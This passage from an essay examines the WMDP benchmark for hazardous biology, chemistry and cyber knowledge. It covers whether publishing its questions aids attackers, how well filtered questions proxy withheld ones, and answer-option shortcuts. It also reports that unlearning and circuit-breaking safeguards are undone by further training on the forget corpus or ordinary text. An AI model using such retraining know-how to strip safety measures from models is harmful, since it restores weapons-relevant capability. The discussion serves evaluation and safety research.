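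Lewis and colleagues give an example of how withholding information can do harm. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. For that reason, the journal agreed to their request to publish their papers without the genetic sequence. This made it harder for an attacker to obtain the toxin, but it also severely limited the number of research groups that could work on a treatment.

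When other laboratories received the organism, they found that the toxin was less distinctive than its discoverers had thought and that, contrary to the discoverers' claim, an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues infer that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess, though they say only that secrecy probably affected the development of a treatment.

Later research makes the original caution look more reasonable. The discoverers were wrong that no treatment would work, since *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* also reports that antitoxin against a known type neutralises the toxin. But the toxin still deserved the special attention they called for, because a review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, adds that existing antitoxins neutralise it less efficiently than they neutralise the reference toxins.

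The precedent supports disclosure only indirectly. Other scientists corrected the error after they received the organism, which is a form of vetted access. A private benchmark with a wrong answer key could benefit in the same way if its owner let independent experts examine it. The stakes also differ. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst likely outcome was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and they would want stronger reasons for disclosing information that could contribute to a pandemic. Many of the disputed tests concern that kind of information.

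### Claims that a model lacks a capability

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think a developer should disclose more when it says its model cannot do something dangerous. If the testers found no such capability, their results contain little for an attacker to exploit. Outsiders also have more reason to check, because the developer is using the claim to show that the model is safe. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish only general information, such as the overall level of risk.

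This is a good argument for publishing the methods and scores behind a claim of inability, but not the questions. A weapons question that one model got wrong is no safer to print, because a later model or a human reader may be able to use it. The argument applies most strongly to the techniques that the Forum placed in Tier 2. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't draw it out, and readers can't tell which unless they know what the testers tried.

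If a company consistently publishes full reports on its weaker models but only a brief statement about its strongest one, readers will infer that the strongest model crossed a threshold. The short report would then conceal less than the company intended, though that may be acceptable, since the public arguably ought to know the level of risk.

### Letting a third party check the missing details

McCaslin and colleagues propose a compromise in their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They developed its 28 criteria in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria include a sample question, the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities, a human score for comparison, and the results that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. When a detail is too hazardous to publish, the developer gives it to an independent third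 party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity.

Letting an outside reviewer see the withheld details answers the strongest objection on each side, because the hazardous details stay out of public view and readers no longer depend entirely on a company that wants to release its product. It also discourages companies from using information hazards as a general excuse, since they would have to explain each sensitive omission to the reviewer.

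The arrangement still depends on a third party with enough expertise, time and independence. Ho and Berg put more trust in outside evaluators than in companies, but found that outside evaluators tested models infrequently and might not get access to the newest ones before release. In two of the cases Ho and Berg examined, the evaluators didn't name the models, so readers could not use the results to compare products.

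RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* would bring in an independent reviewer earlier. Researchers would assess information hazards before a project is approved, soon after it starts, and at the end, scoring each hazard by its probability and impact. Someone other than a benchmark's authors could then object to a set of topics before experts wrote hundreds of questions about them. A third party that sees only the finished report can confirm that an omission was justified, but the sensitive file already exists by then.

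## Whether filtered questions still measure the danger, and whether publishing them adds to it

Publishing a filtered test makes sense only if the remaining questions still measure dangerous knowledge and attackers gain little from reading them. Li and colleagues used the questions they had withheld to check the first condition, and later researchers have examined it closely. People have expressed strong opinions about the second condition but have measured it much less.

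### The check against the withheld questions

If the public biology questions are a good proxy for the 122 withheld ones, a model that does well on one set should do well on the other, and unlearning that lowers its score on one should lower its score on both. Li and colleagues tested this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. It answered 63.7% of the public questions correctly before they applied RMU, their unlearning method, and 31.2% after. Its scores on the withheld questions were similar to its public scores both before and after unlearning.

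It is uncertain how similar the withheld questions are to the public ones in difficulty, because only 122 were withheld. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 63.7%, that is 2.6 percentage points on the 1,273 public questions and 8.5 points on the 122 withheld ones. The gap between the two scores has a margin of about 9 points, so the withheld questions could be noticeably harder for the model even if the scores are close. But chance can't explain the fall of roughly 30 points after unlearning, which is far larger than the margin.

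The result shows only that, in one small model, unlearning that lowered the public score also lowered the score on more sensitive questions of the same kind. Two measurements of one model can't establish that the scores fall together in other models. Li and colleagues also applied RMU to two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, but didn't publish those models' scores on the withheld set, which would have revealed very little about the questions. The experts wrote both sets for the same benchmark, with four options per question, so the comparison can't detect a flaw that the sets share. Neither set measures whether a model can help someone do real harm.

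### How to read a score

Li and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as reassuring but a high one as inconclusive. Ho and Berg interpret biology benchmarks the same way and call high scores "highly ambiguous".

GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio in 2024. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which 100 participants worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Compared with internet access alone, GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most mildly, and the difference was not statistically significant. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, but GPT-4 did not give participants a large, obvious advantage despite its high WMDP-Bio score. Li and colleagues suggest using a high score as a trigger for closer testing, for example by biosecurity experts who try to extract dangerous help from the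 model.

A low WMDP score is reassuring mainly when nobody has tried to lower it. Li and colleagues' unlearning method, RMU, changed only three layers of each model, and they concede that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget corpus, its WMDP-Cyber performance recovered. A low score after unlearning is therefore evidence about what customers can get from the model, but not about what someone with the weights could. Li and colleagues think unlearning can also make an open-weight model safer as released, but acknowledge that it doesn't stop someone from training the knowledge back in. They also warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

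### Guessing from the answer options

EleutherAI found that many WMDP-Bio questions can be answered correctly from the options alone. Always picking the longest option gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers also gave three models the four options without the question, and the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were correct on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the total. One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

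Some of the 405 questions that EleutherAI treats as answerable by shortcuts probably test knowledge. If the options are "bats are birds", "bats are fish", "bats are insects" and "bats are mammals", anyone who knows what a bat is can choose correctly without seeing the question. EleutherAI's results suggest that this matters. Its researchers trained models from scratch, with and without filtering out texts on dual-use biology, and scored each model on both groups of questions.

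| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 answerable from the options | Remaining 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The stronger filter lowered the score by 24 points on the 405 questions but by less than 9 on the rest. If a model could answer the 405 from their form alone, removing biology texts from its training data should have made little difference. But a model might also learn from those texts what a plausible answer looks like, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 405 are defective.

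EleutherAI made two corrected versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 remaining questions. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each answer option to the model separately. The researchers count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, although they had scored about 40% on the original. The original format had apparently let them answer some questions correctly without the relevant knowledge.

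A model could score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest option. Zephyr-7B scored well below that after unlearning, at 31.2%, which suggests that RMU disrupted how the model handles biology questions, rather than only removing its knowledge. The flaw also weakens the check against the withheld set. If the experts tended to make the correct option longest there too, scores on the two sets would agree partly because both are easy to guess.

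### Quiz questions and saturation

Even a well-written quiz may be a poor test of practical ability. Ho and Berg think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than the work of making a weapon, possibly because the benchmark was designed for unlearning research. A quiz can reasonably check whether a method has removed a body of facts, but its score is less useful for judging risk.

The biology score also no longer separates capable models well. Ho and Berg judged WMDP largely saturated in June 2025, meaning that leading models scored too high to be distinguished. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a pre-release risk assessment of a programming model, gives WMDP scores for four open-weight models alongside their results on harder tests, including a text-only part of SecureBio's virology test (VCT) and Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles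 that each model could attempt ten times.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | VCT, text only | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 27.3% | 70.5% | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 40.7% | 61.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 25.7% | 69.0% | 10 |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 23.8% | 63.6% | 10 |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are tied on WMDP-Bio but 13 points apart on VCT. The VCT scores have margins of error of 7 to 8 points each, but the gap is still somewhat larger than chance would normally produce. A reader with only the WMDP-Bio scores would think the two models were equally knowledgeable.

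In cybersecurity the order is reversed. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest WMDP-Cyber score and solved the fewest puzzles, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest score and solved the most. A difference of four puzzles out of 40 could easily be luck, so this doesn't show that knowledge is useless for hacking, but it gives little reason to predict hacking ability from WMDP-Cyber scores. Meta also set up ten practice machines, and none of the four models fully broke into any of them.

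Scores on the other two parts of the benchmark have more room to rise. GPT-4 scored 55.3% on WMDP-Cyber and 64.7% on WMDP-Chem in 2024, and the best scores in Meta's report were 70.5% and 76.5%. Developers can use harder tests of biological knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on four such tests instead of WMDP-Bio. Thirteen models scored between 48% and 61% on one of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

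Saturation is less of a problem for unlearning research. Testing whether a method removes knowledge requires a model that has that knowledge, and a high starting score leaves more room for a measurable drop.

### Too easy to matter, yet a hint where to look

Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, criticised the release within weeks. Its March 2024 newsletter, *Democratizing WMD*, argued that some WMDP questions are too trivial to matter. Its author found the answer to one historical question in a second on Google, and observed that knowing it would neither help nor hinder anyone making a weapon. The newsletter also argued that more specialised questions, though not enough to build anything, give a rogue scientist at least some idea of where to look. It compared this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

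Both complaints can be true, even though they sound contradictory. They are partly about different questions, since WMDP contains both simple historical facts and narrow technical points. They are also about different kinds of help. People can look up an answer in a second only if they already know to ask the question. Every answer in the vault technicians' exam was in a free manual, but the burglar still learned from the exam which bracket technicians worried about.

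However, it is hard to make both complaints fully about the same question. Pointing to a subject reveals almost nothing if the question is easy because the subject is famous, and a question that reveals more by pointing to an obscure subject is no longer trivial. The newsletter also discussed the first version of WMDP, before the authors removed the milder biology questions. That change may have dealt with some of the trivial questions, but it would not have addressed the complaint about hints.

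The WMDP paper says that its questions on constructing a pathogen mostly cover what is in routine online sources. It doesn't say this about the rest of the benchmark. The remark is a good reply to the worry that WMDP publishes secret facts, but a weaker one to the worry that it gives hints.

### What an attacker gains from the answers, the topics and the corpus

The answer key has lost most of its value since 2024, because an attacker who has the questions can now give them to a free model that gets about 86% of the biology ones right. The key could still help a novice by correcting the 170 or so wrong answers and confirming the others. But the model got that score when it was shown the four options for each question, so the attacker would still need the published questions.

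The remaining hazard is mostly in the selection of topics. The WMDP paper lists its categories and the number of questions in each. Some are whole fields of research, such as viral vectors, which also have important medical uses, so the list alone doesn't narrow a search very far, though the individual questions narrow it more. Chatbots can also supply some of this guidance. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots identified candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise shows that WMDP is not an attacker's only source of suggestions, although it doesn't show that a chatbot's choices would match the experts'.

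The closer the public questions are in subject to the withheld ones, the better they work as a proxy, but the more a careful reader can learn from them about what the experts withheld. If the public questions are a good proxy, then the "roadmap" worry that Li and colleagues raise would be more serious. They also acknowledge that WMDP, as a fixed set of questions, can't anticipate new threats, so it becomes both a worse test and a worse guide as it ages.

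Experiments with the forget corpora come closest to measuring what an attacker could gain from the release. Training on the cybersecurity corpus restored what unlearning had suppressed, as described above, but an attacker may not need such a corpus. EleutherAI tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, and found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. It was much harder to train hazardous knowledge into models that had never learned it, and they substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on the biology corpus.

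The corpus was more useful when models could consult it as a reference. EleutherAI had a language model write 1,000 questions from abstracts in the biology corpus, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. A real attacker would first have to find the right paper among more than 24,000, but the result still supports the decision to restrict the corpus more tightly than the questions.

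None of this measures actual harm. Lux Capital, Ho and Berg, and Chan and colleagues report no attack traced to WMDP, and no experiment on whether reading its questions helps a person plan one. The lack of a traced attack is only weakly reassuring, because attackers would rarely reveal which files had helped them. Researchers could test the attention hazard more directly by giving one group the questions and another only the internet, then asking both to list the areas of research that worry experts most. They could report how much the questions helped without publishing the lists.

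### What publication made possible

The benefits of publishing WMDP are easier to document. Ho and Berg found that it was one of the three most common public benchmarks in AI companies' reports on biological risk. They took some of the WMDP scores from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta used all three parts of the benchmark.

Meta's report shows how a developer can use WMDP even when scores are high. Code World Model's score of 78.1% on WMDP-Bio doesn't show that it is harmless, but Meta argued that releasing it would add little risk because it performed at or below the level of comparable models that anyone could already download. To make that comparison, Meta needed tests it could run on other companies' models as well as its own. But Meta also relied on private tests and practical tasks, and its case would have been much weaker with WMDP alone.

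Publishing the questions also let outsiders find flaws in them. EleutherAI, for example, found that the longest option is correct 46% of the time. A private test written in the same way could have the same defect, and readers of a company's report would see only a respectable-looking score.

Publishing WMDP has most helped research on removing hazardous knowledge, which was its main purpose. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute used the biology corpus to draw up 6,178 terms for their filter, used the questions to measure what the resulting models knew, and then used the corpus again to attack those models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training, a substantial advance on earlier safeguards for open-weight models, which usually failed within several hundred. However, no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it relevant texts to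 read. And because experts had written WMDP questions from papers in the corpus, a filter based on it may remove the facts on the test more thoroughly than other knowledge that is just as dangerous.

Lux Capital doubted that such methods could ever spare legitimate science, because weapons research and ordinary biology share so much knowledge. RMU gave some support to that doubt by lowering Zephyr-7B's score on a general virology test from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. EleutherAI's filtering did better, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities, but it removed some knowledge a working virologist would want. Li and colleagues propose giving approved scientists access to the original model, which would reduce this problem if the company keeps control of the model's weights.
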